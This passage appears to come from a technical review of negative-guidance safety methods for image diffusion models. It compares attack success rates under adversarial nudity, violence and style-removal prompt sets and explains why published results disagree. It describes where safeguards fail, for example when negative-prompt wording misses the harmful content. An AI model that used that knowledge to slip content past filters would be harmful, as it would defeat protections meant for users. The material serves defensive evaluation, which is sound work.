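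Tests on images used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The task was to remove one class, such as the digit 0 or aeroplanes, by steering an unconditional model away from the predictions of a second model trained only on that class. The researchers used a classifier to count the forbidden images that remained, and also measured FID and how evenly the output covered the other nine classes. They compared DNG with the sign-flipped rule and SLD over a range of strengths, for four classes in each dataset. When very few forbidden images remained, DNG had the best FID and covered the other classes most evenly in every case.

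At weaker settings, SLD could have a better FID than DNG on CIFAR-10, for example when the share of images showing the forbidden class had fallen from 10 to 3 per cent. DNG also did not fully restore the ideal distribution. After it removed the digit 0, the digits 1 and 7, which look least like a 0, appeared too often, and similar digits such as 2 and 5 appeared too rarely. DNG had therefore reduced, but not eliminated, the constant rule's bias towards images as unlike the concept as possible.

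The evidence for text prompts is much more limited. On Stable Diffusion 2, Koulischer and colleagues used five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as a description of a British breakfast, which usually produces eggs. They ran each prompt with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"), and measured how similar each result was to the image made without negative guidance. Ideally, the unrelated negative prompt would leave the image unchanged.

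Their score subtracts the similarity under the related negative prompt from the similarity under the unrelated one, so a higher score means that the method changes images more for related negative prompts than for unrelated ones. DNG averaged 0.052. The paper gives an average of 0.007 for the constant rule, but the five values in its table average 0.012. DNG scored higher on every prompt, and its weight stayed far lower for unrelated negative prompts. But the researchers did not use an object detector to check whether the eggs had gone, and they chose the settings separately for each prompt. They also note that raising λ₀ does not always strengthen the effect, because a stronger push can lower the estimated posterior, which then weakens the push.

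### Is there a class called "not nudity"?

Choi and colleagues object that DNG suits closed sets of labels but not open-ended text. Each CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of ten classes, so "not an aeroplane" means the other nine. Concepts described in text have vague boundaries and combine with one another, and Choi and colleagues argue that "not c" therefore does not define a single coherent alternative against which to normalise a probability.

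This objection is partly about definition and partly about measurement. If the posterior p(c|x) is meaningful for a vague concept, so is 1 − p(c|x), and the derivation doesn't require the remaining images to resemble each other. Measurement is the more serious problem, because the prior p(c) for an arbitrary phrase is unknown, and small errors in a high posterior cause large errors in the odds. Overestimating a posterior of 0.98 as 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99.

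With a text prompt, DNG would need the prediction for images that fit both the prompt and the concept in order to steer away from nudity within the images that fit the prompt. Koulischer and colleagues substitute ε_n for this prediction. Choi and colleagues found that this brought little benefit in their tests, so they used ε_p + ε_n − ε_∅, an approximation from work on composing concepts. DNG steers away from the difference between the substituted prediction and ε_p, which in their version is the ordinary concept direction, ε_n − ε_∅. Their "DNG" baseline therefore differs from the original rule for text, and its steering vector does not vanish when ε_p equals ε_n.

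In their version, the estimated posterior stayed too low for the push to have much effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Raising λ₀ from 1 to 10 made attacks slightly more successful. Raising the temperature helped, and they settled on 1.5, although Koulischer and colleagues had proposed values below 1 to damp the estimate. A temperature above 1 exaggerates the evidence, so the result is no longer a posterior in the sense of the derivation. The higher temperature also caused saturated or blurred pictures, and capping the weight to prevent this weakened the suppression.

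### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues' own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), replaces the odds with a score that need not lie between 0 and 1. They start from the average of log p(c|x_0) over the finished images x_0 that the user's prompt leads to. Bayes' rule splits this logarithm into two parts:

log p(c|x_0) = log p(c) + log [p(x_0|c) / p(x_0)]

The score omits the first part because it does not depend on the prompt. The average of the second part is the difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one distribution differs from another. One compares the prompt's images with the model's images in general, and the other compares the prompt's images with images of the concept. The score is therefore high when the prompt has a strong effect and its images resemble images of the concept.

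Every reverse step draws from a Gaussian with the same variance whatever the prompt, and the divergence between two such Gaussians is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The centres depend on the noise predictions, so each step contributes a multiple of

‖ε_p − ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_p − ε_n‖²

which is the relative measure from the discussion of the alignment gap. With d again standing for the concept direction, multiplying out the squares gives 2ε_p · d + b, where b = ‖ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_n‖² does not involve the prompt's prediction.

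During sampling, CRG combines the evidence from earlier steps, H, with a term for the current estimate of the finished image:

CP = (k/2)(2ε_p · d + b) + H

CP stands for concept presence, and k sets how much the current estimate counts. If CP is no higher than a threshold τ, the sampler uses ε_p unchanged. Otherwise, CRG looks for the smallest change to ε_p that brings the score down to τ. Because CP is linear in the prediction, all the predictions that satisfy the limit lie on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The nearest acceptable prediction is then the point where a perpendicular from ε_p meets that boundary:

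ε̂ = ε_p − ω(ε_n − ε_∅), with ω = (CP − τ) / (k‖ε_n − ε_∅‖²)

This example uses invented numbers to check the formula. Let ε_∅ = (0, 0), ε_n = (2, 0), ε_p = (1.5, 0.7), k = 1 and H = 2. The concept direction is (2, 0), its squared length is 4, and b = −4. The score is ½(6 − 4) + 2 = 3. With a threshold of τ = 1, the weight is (3 − 1)/(1 × 4) = 0.5, so the new prediction is (1.5, 0.7) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0.7). Its score is ½(2 − 4) + 2 = 1, which equals the threshold, and its second component is still 0.7.

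In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by a further factor (1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4). In the example, this would lower the score to −0.6 instead of 1. The correction is then larger than needed to meet the limit, but it still applies only when the score is above the threshold.

The weight grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, so it does not rise sharply as the odds do near a posterior of 1. But it is also divided by the squared length of the concept direction, ‖d‖², which makes it sensitive when ‖d‖ is small. If the earlier evidence H alone exceeds τ at such a step, the sampler has to make a large change to a prediction that hardly affects the score. With an excess of 2, k = 1 and ‖d‖² = 0.04, the weight is 50 and the correction has a length of 10, compared with 1 in the example above.

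CRG also still depends on the prior, although the derivation leaves it out. A limit on log [p(x_0|c)/p(x_0)] is a limit on log p(c|x_0) minus log p(c), so choosing τ implicitly sets a tolerance relative to the prior. The score also cannot be a literal log ratio. The threshold on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 30, and e³⁰ is about 10 trillion, so an image at the threshold would have a posterior above 1 unless the concept's prior were below one in 10 trillion. Choi and colleagues call the score a surrogate and found that it correlates strongly with the output of the nudity detector NudeNet. The score's scale varies between models, and they set τ to 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 on SDXL and 0 on Stable Diffusion 3. They set k to 16 on the first two models and 1,024 on Stable Diffusion 3.

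The threshold τ controls how much CRG alters harmless pictures. Choi and colleagues computed FID against images from the unmodified model, so a low value means little has changed. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised FID from 31.16 to 52.05. At the chosen threshold of 30, FID was 36.05, compared with 51.74 for constant negative guidance and 55.97 for their version of DNG. CRG also had the lowest attack success rate on five of six sets of adversarial nudity prompts. Part of that success may come from the negative prompt's wording, since Choi and colleagues chose its terms by their presence scores on images from two of those sets. When the negative prompt instead used eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok, CRG let through somewhat more attacks on both of those sets, but still fewer than constant guidance did.

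Generating an image took 4.80 seconds with CRG, 4.82 with DNG and 3.20 without a safeguard. The constant baseline also took 3.20 seconds, even though its published formula subtracts ε_n − ε_∅ from ε_p and so needs a third prediction. The software may have run the plain rule, which needs only two.

Users can also limit two concepts in the same run by applying one correction after the other. With violence and nudity, this suppressed both about as well as separate runs did and raised the time to 6.42 seconds. But the second correction can push the prediction back over the first limit unless the two concept directions are perpendicular.

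Matching the push to the evidence can fail where a constant push would partly work, because CRG and DNG measure the concept with the same words that they steer away from. If those words don't cover the harmful content, the estimate misses it too. In the earlier invented example, the negative prompt "blood" had a concept direction of (1, 0.1), and a prompt for an armed fight had the prediction (0.2, 0.8), mostly weapons. The evidence from a single step is 2 × 0.28 − 1.01 = −0.45. With a threshold of zero and no earlier evidence, CRG would leave the prediction unchanged. A constant push would also miss the weapons, but it would reduce the blood.

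### PU Steering

DNG and CRG judge each image by its own history. PU Steering, which Takagi and Sugiyama published in October 2026, generates many images together and uses the whole group to estimate the posterior. Its target is

p(x) · (1 − p(c|x))^λ

At λ = 0 this is the model's ordinary distribution, and a higher λ more strictly excludes images that might contain the concept. At λ = 16, an image with a 0.01 posterior probability of containing the concept keeps 85 per cent of its original weight, one with 0.1 keeps 19 per cent, and one with 0.5 keeps one part in 65,536.

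"PU" stands for positive–unlabeled learning, a way to train a classifier without examples of one of its two classes. Takagi and Sugiyama have no collection of images labelled "not c", but they have positive examples of the concept and can draw unlabelled images from the model. If a share π of the unlabelled images shows the concept, then

p(x) = π · p(x|c) + (1 − π) · p(x|not c)

Suppose the model draws 1,000 images and π is 0.1, so about 100 of them contain the concept. If all 1,000 are labelled harmless, the classifier's total error includes a contribution from those 100. The positive examples provide an estimate of that contribution, and subtracting it leaves the error on the 900 harmless images. This defines "not c" as what remains of the model's distribution once the concept is removed, which meets the definitional part of Choi and colleagues' objection. The method still requires a value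 for π.

The images in a run are called particles, and each carries a weight. At every sampling step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It moves each particle to a less noisy image with an existing method of negative guidance, such as SLD or DNG.
2. It compares the probability of that move under the unguided model with its probability under the guided one. The ratio updates a weight that makes the guided particles representative of the unguided model again.
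3. It retrains a small classifier on the positive examples and the reweighted particles.
4. It updates a second weight, which combines the same ratio with the factor (1 − f)^λ, where f is the classifier's estimate of the posterior.
5. If a few particles hold most of the second weight, it redraws the group in proportion to that weight, so that promising images are copied and unpromising ones disappear.

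The existing method only proposes moves, and the weights correct its bias. When the operator has no reference images, the same particles can also serve as positive examples. A third weight, calculated from the concept's noise predictions, then makes them representative of the concept's distribution.

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that a version of this algorithm is asymptotically exact, meaning that averages over the weighted particles converge to their values under the target as the number of particles and positive examples grows without limit. The classifier's errors at early steps do not matter in that limit, because the factors from successive steps cancel and only the final classifier remains. The constant rule is not asymptotically exact, because running it more often produces more images with the same bias.

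The guarantee is narrower than the word "exact" suggests. The proof assumes that the classifier can represent the true log odds and that the posterior always stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The second assumption means that every image the model can make has a nonzero probability in the target, so even a perfect sampler would sometimes produce the concept. The theorem also uses a separate group of particles to train the classifier, while the practical algorithm uses a single group. The target is built from the pretrained model's distribution and the operator's description of the concept, so it inherits the errors of both.

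Takagi and Sugiyama first tested the method on three-dimensional points from 12 Gaussian clusters, three of them forbidden, with 1,024 particles and 50 random layouts. They used two measures for which lower is better, the average concept posterior of the generated points and the points' distance to the true target, calculated from how far they would have to move to match it.

| Method | Average concept posterior | Distance to the target |
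|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Sign-flipped rule, λ = 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Sign-flipped rule, λ = 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| DNG, λ₀ = 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| DNG, λ₀ = 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Sampler with the true score of the target | 0.012 | 1.5 |

The sign-flipped rule avoided the forbidden clusters but ended up much farther from the target than unguided sampling, as expected from the analysis of its density. In the sample plots, its points gathered in only a few of the nine permitted clusters. DNG at λ₀ = 1 should reach the target if its posterior is right. It came close but left four times as much of the concept as the sampler with the true score, and this excess reflects the error in the estimated posterior. PU Steering almost matched the sampler with the true score.

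On CIFAR-10, Takagi and Sugiyama ran groups of 128 particles and used 200 reference images to specify each forbidden class. Their method achieved better FID and class balance than the Safe Denoiser, which it also used to propose moves. Because both the group and the reference set were small, they replaced the positive–unlabeled loss with an ordinary classification loss, so the theorem does not directly cover this experiment.

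Their test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used a single prompt, "a painting of a cafe terrace at night under a starry sky", which often produces pictures in Van Gogh's style. That style was the forbidden concept, which they specified by adding the painter's name to the prompt, and SLD proposed the moves. An independently trained detector estimated the probability that each of 2,048 images showed the style. For comparison, the researchers generated 8,192 images without any safeguard and kept the quarter that looked least like Van Gogh's work. The average probability for those images was 0.238.

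With 128 particles and λ = 16, PU Steering reached 0.235 and an FID of 28.10 relative to such a selection, better on both measures than SLD or DNG at any strength tested. Its pictures still showed a café at night, in a variety of painting styles. The sign-flipped rule reduced the style only when FID rose above 80. PU Steering's result is good for a hard case in which wanted and unwanted content overlap, but the prompt is an ordinary one, so the result does not show how well the method would work against prompts designed to defeat it.

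PU Steering takes a lot of computation if the user needs only one image. Each particle is a separate image being generated, and every step needs at least three noise predictions for it: one unconditional, one for the prompt, and one for the prompt with the style added. With 128 particles and 50 steps, that is at least 19,200 passes through the network, compared with 100 for one image under the plain rule. If the user wants the whole group, it is about 150 passes per image. Smaller groups do worse. With 64 particles, the average probability of the style rose to 0.276 and FID to 33.46. Copying particles can also reduce variety. The sampler adds fresh noise to each copy, so copies made early grow apart, but those made near the end are likely to look almost the same.

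### A signed target and an external classifier

A related idea expresses avoidance as subtraction between two distributions. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, take a wanted distribution p⁺ and an unwanted one p⁻ and aim at (1 + α)p⁺ − αp⁻, which becomes negative wherever the unwanted distribution dominates. The sampler adds a multiple of v⁺ − v⁻, the difference between the two predicted velocities, to v⁺. With r = p⁻/p⁺, the multiple is

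αr / (1 + α − αr)

At α = 1, the multiple is 0.05 for r = 0.1, 1 for r = 1 and 19 for r = 1.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 2, where the target reaches zero. Liao and colleagues prove that, with exact velocities and an exact ratio, almost no path enters the negative region. Real samplers take finite steps and have to cap the multiple, so the barrier is weaker in practice. DNG is the special case in which p⁺ is the model's ordinary distribution and α equals the prior odds p(c)/(1 − p(c)), which makes the multiple exactly the posterior odds. A larger α excludes more than DNG does. Liao and colleagues estimate r with a trained classifier or by tracking it along the path. They report less nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 under adversarial prompts, without a loss in CLIP or aesthetic scores.

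Safe Text Embedding Guidance, which Na, Kang and colleagues proposed in 2025, gets its evidence of the concept from a classifier outside the diffusion model. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the pretrained classifier assesses the estimated clean image during sampling, and its output feeds back into the denoising. The method changes the prompt's embedding instead of adding a term to the noise prediction. Because the classifier does not rely on the words of a negative prompt, it can respond to content that those words miss, but only within the categories it has learned. It also has to classify blurred estimates early in sampling. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the method altered ordinary pictures more than CRG did, with an FID of 65.37 against 36.05, and let more nudity through on all six sets of adversarial prompts.

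## What the tests show and why they disagree

Researchers usually compare safeguards by running them on the same adversarial prompts and counting the forbidden images that still appear. Jain and colleagues did this for TraSCE, and Choi and colleagues did it for Concept Removal Guidance (CRG). Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same families of prompts, but they got very different results for several safeguards, including TraSCE.

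### How the tests work

Both papers use four published sets of prompts designed to produce nudity. Ring-A-Bell has 95 prompts at each of three lengths (16, 38 and 77 tokens), P4D has 151 prompts, UnlearnDiff has 142 and MMA-Diffusion has 1,000. The model generates an image for each prompt, and NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. An attack counts as successful if a relevant score exceeds a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set at 0.45 and Choi and colleagues at 0.6. An image whose highest relevant score is 0.5 therefore counts as a successful attack under Jain and colleagues' threshold but not under Choi and colleagues'.

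The results also depend on which body parts count as nudity. On Ring-A-Bell, Jain and colleagues used an older version of NudeNet and ignored buttocks and male chests to match earlier work, but they counted both on the other three sets.

To measure damage to ordinary pictures, both teams generated images from harmless captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and calculated FID and CLIP score. Their FID values are not comparable. Jain and colleagues used 10,000 images and obtained 16.71 for the unprotected model, while Choi and colleagues used 1,000 captions and measured the distance from the unprotected model's own images. TraSCE has an FID of 17.41 in the first test and 57.11 in the second. FID also depends on the number of images. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, the same safeguard's FID fell from 20.95 to 17.14 when the researchers used all 30,000 captions instead of the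 first 10,000.

### Nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with Jain and colleagues' figure before the slash and Choi and colleagues' after it. SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, and DNG is Choi and colleagues' version of Dynamic Negative Guidance. The methods in the last four rows change the model's weights.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | Ring-A-Bell, 38 tokens | Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
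|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 92.6 | 87.4 / 92.6 | 85.3 / 89.5 | 98.7 / 85.4 | 69.7 / 65.5 | 95.7 / 94.9 |
| "Negative prompting" | 34.7 / 21.1 | 28.4 / 21.1 | 17.9 / 16.8 | 24.0 / 33.8 | 7.8 / 18.3 | 44.4 / 45.3 |
| SLD | 42.1 / 78.9 | 32.6 / 80.0 | 23.2 / 68.5 | 35.8 / 78.8 | 9.2 / 50.7 | 52.1 / 88.5 |
| SAFREE | 55.8 / 50.5 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 35.8 / 36.8 | 40.8 / 52.9 | 10.6 / 27.5 | 36.4 / 61.1 |
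| TraSCE | 2.1 / 16.8 | 2.1 / 22.1 | 1.1 / 15.8 | 4.0 / 29.1 | 0.7 / 13.4 | 16.6 / 49.0 |
| DNG | – / 22.1 | – / 20.0 | – / 20.0 | – / 22.5 | – / 18.3 | – / 13.9 |
| CRG | – / 1.1 | – / 2.1 | – / 2.1 | – / 2.6 | – / 5.9 | – / 16.4 |
| ESD | 35.8 / 2.1 | 29.5 / 5.3 | 20.0 / 4.2 | 9.3 / 15.2 | 15.5 / 29.6 | 12.7 / 24.2 |
| MACE | 0.0 / 13.7 | 0.0 / 17.9 | 2.1 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 15.9 | 2.8 / 15.5 | 0.5 / 12.7 |
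| UCE | 12.6 / 15.8 | 9.5 / 11.6 | 10.5 / 15.8 | 29.9 / 29.8 | 9.9 / 12.0 | 17.7 / 36.4 |
| RECE | 5.3 / 8.4 | 4.2 / 9.5 | 5.3 / 4.2 | 21.8 / 37.7 | 5.6 / 15.5 | 13.3 / 69.5 |

In both papers, an ordinary negative prompt stops more than half of the attacks on every set. The results differ on how much TraSCE adds. On the 16-token set, Jain and colleagues counted 33 successful attacks with a negative prompt and 2 with TraSCE, while Choi and colleagues counted 20 and 16. On the 38-token set and on MMA-Diffusion, Choi and colleagues found that TraSCE, which was meant to improve on the negative prompt, did slightly worse than it.

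Chance alone cannot explain the difference between the two TraSCE results. With 95 prompts, two successes are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 7 per cent, and 16 successes with a rate of about 11 to 26 per cent. The difference between 33 and 20 successes for negative prompting is closer to what chance could produce.

### Looking for the cause

The negative prompts differ, but their wording explains little of the gap. In their main comparison, Choi and colleagues ran TraSCE with its original terms. When they replaced these with their own seven terms, its attack success rate fell only from 29.1 to 27.8 per cent on P4D, from 13.4 to 11.3 on UnlearnDiff and from 49.0 to 43.1 on MMA-Diffusion. For negative prompting, replacing their seven terms with eight suggested by Grok changed the rates by at most three points. A list mostly about other harms, like SLD's default text, could make a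 much larger difference, but every list in this comparison is about nudity and sex.

The two papers may also use different rules. Jain and colleagues tested the plain rule. Choi and colleagues define negative prompting by the sign-flipped formula, but judging by their running times, they may have used the plain rule too. Choi and colleagues' rates are lower on Ring-A-Bell, higher on P4D and UnlearnDiff, and almost the same on MMA-Diffusion, whereas a consistently weaker or stronger rule should move all the rates in the same direction. Jain and colleagues took their Ring-A-Bell rates for negative prompting from the paper that introduced that set, though they reran the test as a check. TraSCE's own results don't depend on what the baseline is called.

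A lower detection threshold flags more images, so the 0.45 in Jain and colleagues' tests should have given TraSCE higher attack success rates than the 0.6 in Choi and colleagues' tests, the opposite of the reported difference. The different NudeNet versions and lists of body parts could still affect the rates, particularly for borderline images. Any such effect would barely show in the rates without a safeguard, because most of those images are probably explicit enough for any version to flag.

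#### The sampler

The best-supported explanation for part of the gap is the sampler. Choi and colleagues' main tests used the standard DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step. They repeated some tests with DPM-Solver++, a deterministic sampler, in which the prompt and the initial noise fully determine the picture. The attack success rates were, in per cent:

| Set | Safeguard | Jain and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, fresh noise | Choi and colleagues, deterministic |
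|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | None | 98.7 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| P4D | Negative prompting | 24.0 | 33.8 | 29.8 |
| P4D | TraSCE | 4.0 | 29.1 | 13.9 |
| UnlearnDiff | None | 69.7 | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| UnlearnDiff | Negative prompting | 7.8 | 18.3 | 14.1 |
| UnlearnDiff | TraSCE | 0.7 | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | None | 95.7 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | Negative prompting | 44.4 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| MMA-Diffusion | TraSCE | 16.6 | 49.0 | 55.4 |

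On P4D and UnlearnDiff, the deterministic sampler closes 60 to 70 per cent of the gap for TraSCE and restores its clear advantage over the negative prompt. The rates without a safeguard also move towards Jain and colleagues' figures, which suggests that they sampled deterministically. Their printed algorithm supports this because it adds no fresh noise, although they call a similar formula in the appendix DDPM sampling.

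Some of these prompts come with a fixed random seed, which may affect the results because a prompt that works from one starting point may fail when each step adds new noise. The added noise might also undo some of TraSCE's small shifts to the noisy image. Neither idea has direct evidence.

The choice of sampler does not explain the disagreement on MMA-Diffusion, because TraSCE's result with the deterministic sampler was even further from the one Jain and colleagues reported. Choi and colleagues did not repeat the Ring-A-Bell tests with the deterministic sampler, so it is unknown how much the sampler contributed to the difference between 2.1 and 16.8 per cent.

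#### Settings and software

Jain and colleagues chose TraSCE's settings for each task on prompts that they did not use in the final tests. If Choi and colleagues used different settings, the steering step may have been too weak. The step was probably running, because an image took 11.59 seconds with TraSCE and 3.20 with a negative prompt. But weak steering alone would not explain their Ring-A-Bell results. In Jain and colleagues' ablation, the unconditional-anchored rule without any steering let through 11.6, 10.5 and 4.2 per cent of attacks on the 16-, 38- and 77-token sets, while Choi and colleagues report 16.8, 22.1 and 15.8 per cent for the complete method. Something else must also differ between the two tests, possibly the software, since Choi and colleagues cite the 2024 version of TraSCE.

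RECE edits the model itself, so it needs no negative prompt and has no steering to adjust. Yet its attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion is 13.3 per cent in one paper and 69.5 per cent in the other. That difference has to come from the test conditions or from the copy of the edited model.

*Decoupled Safety Control*, by a third team, provides a partial independent check. It tests several of the same methods on MMA-Diffusion under the conditions Choi and colleagues used (the DDPM sampler and a threshold of 0.6), but it reports no figures for TraSCE or plain negative prompting.

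| Safeguard on MMA-Diffusion | Jain and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | *Decoupled Safety Control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| SAFREE | 36.4 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| RECE | 13.3 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| ESD | 12.7 | 24.2 | 62.8 |

The third team's results for SAFREE and RECE support Choi and colleagues. Jain and colleagues report that they could not reproduce all of SAFREE's published results, so they relied on their own runs. The third team's SAFREE figures match those in the Safety-Guided Flow paper to the last digit on all three prompt sets, so they are not a fully independent measurement. They may have been copied or generated with the same published code and seeds.

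ESD's results are hard to reconcile across the three papers. On the 16-token Ring-A-Bell set, Jain and colleagues report a rate of 35.8 per cent and Choi and colleagues report 2.1 per cent. Jain and colleagues took their figure from the paper that introduced the set. ESD has several variants, and Jain and colleagues used one for styles and another for objects, so the papers may have tested different models under the same name.

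Even within one paper, the results for different methods may come from separate runs. Jain and colleagues' percentages for P4D imply 151 images for TraSCE, 150 for plain negative prompting, and 147 for RECE and SAFREE. The missing images can't account for the large gaps between methods.

#### Authors testing their own method

Each team found its own method best among the safeguards that leave the weights unchanged, except on one set, where DNG beat CRG. This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers know how to adjust their own method and often run competing methods with default settings.

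Choi and colleagues compared settings for CRG on P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion, three of the sets on which they also report its final results. They used images from two of these sets to help choose CRG's negative terms. With negative terms from Grok, CRG still did best on P4D and UnlearnDiff, but on MMA-Diffusion it let through 27.1 per cent of attacks, compared with 22.9 per cent for DNG.

The ranking also depends on the strength at which a competing method is run. Choi and colleagues ran DNG at a temperature of 1.5. At 2.0, it would have let through only 7.9 per cent of attacks on MMA-Diffusion, half of CRG's rate, with some further harm to ordinary images. To address this problem, they plot attack success against CLIP score over a range of settings, and CRG does better in that comparison. No test of CRG by another team is available to confirm the result.

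The evidence is therefore strongest that a negative prompt greatly reduces nudity on these sets but does not eliminate it. Both teams found that TraSCE provides an additional benefit on P4D and UnlearnDiff with a deterministic sampler, so that result is well supported. TraSCE's near-perfect scores on Ring-A-Bell need another test under fully specified conditions.

### Violence

Both teams tested Ring-A-Bell prompts aimed at violence, and two of the three groups of 250 prompts appear in both papers. In Jain and colleagues' test, a plain negative prompt of only two words had almost no effect. In Choi and colleagues' test, the two rules that adjust the strength of the push to the evidence did much better. Depending on the group, 25 to 30 per cent of attacks succeeded against CRG and 35 to 40 per cent against DNG. The rates were 54 to 68 per cent for TraSCE, 61 to 74 for SAFREE and 63 to 76 for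 constant negative guidance. CRG also changed ordinary pictures least, with an FID of 37.63 against 50.76 for constant guidance.

Methods that edit the weights offered little protection in Jain and colleagues' test. Attacks succeeded 86.0 per cent of the time against ESD, 89.2 per cent against RECE and 89.8 per cent against UCE, compared with 50.0 per cent against TraSCE. A concept that is hard to describe in a negative prompt is evidently also hard to erase from a model using a text description.

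Protection against one concept does not extend to another, so an operator has to name every kind of harm they want to suppress. With CRG set to suppress nudity, 87 to 91 per cent of the violent attacks still succeeded. With CRG set to suppress violence, 93.8 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded.

### Artistic style

Choi and colleagues tested the removal of Van Gogh's style with 100 prompts divided among Van Gogh and four other painters. Thirty people looked at the 100 images from each method, without knowing which method had produced them, and chose the most likely painter from the five. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did the same task separately.

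| Safeguard | Van Gogh recognised by GPT-4o | Van Gogh recognised by people | Other painters recognised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Negative prompting | 40% | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 41.8% | 81.4% |
| TraSCE | 40% | 43.4% | 81.5% |
| DNG | 15% | 30.4% | 72.4% |
| CRG | 10% | 25.9% | 82.0% |

CRG brought recognition of the target painter close to chance without making the other four painters harder to recognise. DNG also removed much of the target's style, but it made the other four harder to recognise. Negative prompting did slightly better than TraSCE with human judges, so TraSCE's complicated rule brought no visible benefit here. The judges agreed with one another in 68.2 per cent of pairwise comparisons, which is reasonable for a choice among five painters.

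The results from automated judges are less reliable. The scores move in steps of 5 percentage points, which suggests that each method was tested on only 20 Van Gogh images, so a single image can change the ranking. Results for the same images also vary with the model used as the judge. After SAFREE, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised Van Gogh in 25 per cent of the images and Qwen3-VL in 85 per cent. In a related test on SDXL, where the aim was to remove the actor Brad Pitt, GPT-4o-mini recognised him in none of CRG's images and Qwen3-VL in 25 per cent.

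The two papers report similar results for TraSCE's removal of Van Gogh's style. GPT-4o still recognised the style in 41.2 per cent of images in Jain and colleagues' test and 40 per cent in Choi and colleagues' test. The figures were much higher for edited models, at 75 per cent for RECE, 80 per cent for UCE and 100 per cent for ESD. However, RECE and UCE preserved the other painters' styles better than TraSCE did.

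Jain and colleagues also asked 23 people to compare TraSCE, ESD and SLD on eight prompts. TraSCE received 45.6 per cent of the votes for the image least like Van Gogh's work that still followed the prompt, and 50.5 per cent of the votes for image quality. SLD received 36.4 per cent of the votes on style but only 16.3 per cent on quality. The comparison did not include a plain negative prompt, so it does not show whether people would notice what TraSCE adds to one.

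### Newer models

Choi and colleagues tested SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and Jain and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev. The table gives attack success rates for nudity as percentages.

| Model | Safeguard | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 74.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| SDXL | Negative prompting | 20.5 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| SDXL | DNG | 14.6 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| SDXL | CRG | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
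| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 67.5 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Negative prompting | 13.9 | 20.4 | 9.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DNG | 13.2 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CRG | 6.0 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 49.0 | 23.9 | 11.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | TraSCE | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The modified rules remain effective on these models, but the tests are easier. Without any safeguard, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced nudity in about 95 per cent of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 11.8 per cent on FLUX.1-dev. An old prompt may fail on a new model because the text encoder represents it differently or because the model was trained on less nudity. The low rates on these models therefore partly reflect outdated prompts.

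The Ring-A-Bell prompts transferred better to FLUX.1-dev. TraSCE reduced their success from 83.2 to 9.5 per cent at 16 tokens, from 82.1 to 3.2 at 38, and from 82.1 to 7.4 at 77. FID on harmless captions rose only from 20.41 to 21.41. These results include no plain negative prompt for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit is specific to TraSCE and how much comes from negative prompting in general.

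CRG's advantage in preserving ordinary images disappeared on the newer models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CRG had a much lower FID than constant guidance on COCO captions and on PartiPrompts, a varied set of 1,632 harmless prompts (25.08 against 40.93). On COCO captions, the two methods scored 44.77 and 44.81 with SDXL, and 35.46 and 35.83 with Stable Diffusion 3. CRG still let through fewer attacks. Generating an SDXL image took 8.68 seconds with CRG, 25.12 with TraSCE and 6.01 without a safeguard.

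*Decoupled Safety Control* reports that adding a control method to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 also reduced the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell, from 27.8 to 3.8 per cent.

### Compared with changing the weights

In Jain and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the safest models were those edited with AdvUnlearn and Unlearn-Saliency, which stopped every attack on all four prompt sets. Unlearn-Saliency made image quality much worse, raising FID from the unprotected model's 16.71 to 44.20. AdvUnlearn kept FID at 18.77, but its CLIP score fell from 0.304 to 0.286, so its images matched their captions less well. TraSCE let through more attacks but kept a CLIP score of 0.299.

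Choi and colleagues did not test those two methods. In their comparison, CRG let through fewer attacks than any of the five edited models on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where MACE let through 12.7 per cent and CRG 16.4 per cent. The choice between editing and guidance therefore depends on which edited models a paper includes and whose measurements a reader trusts.

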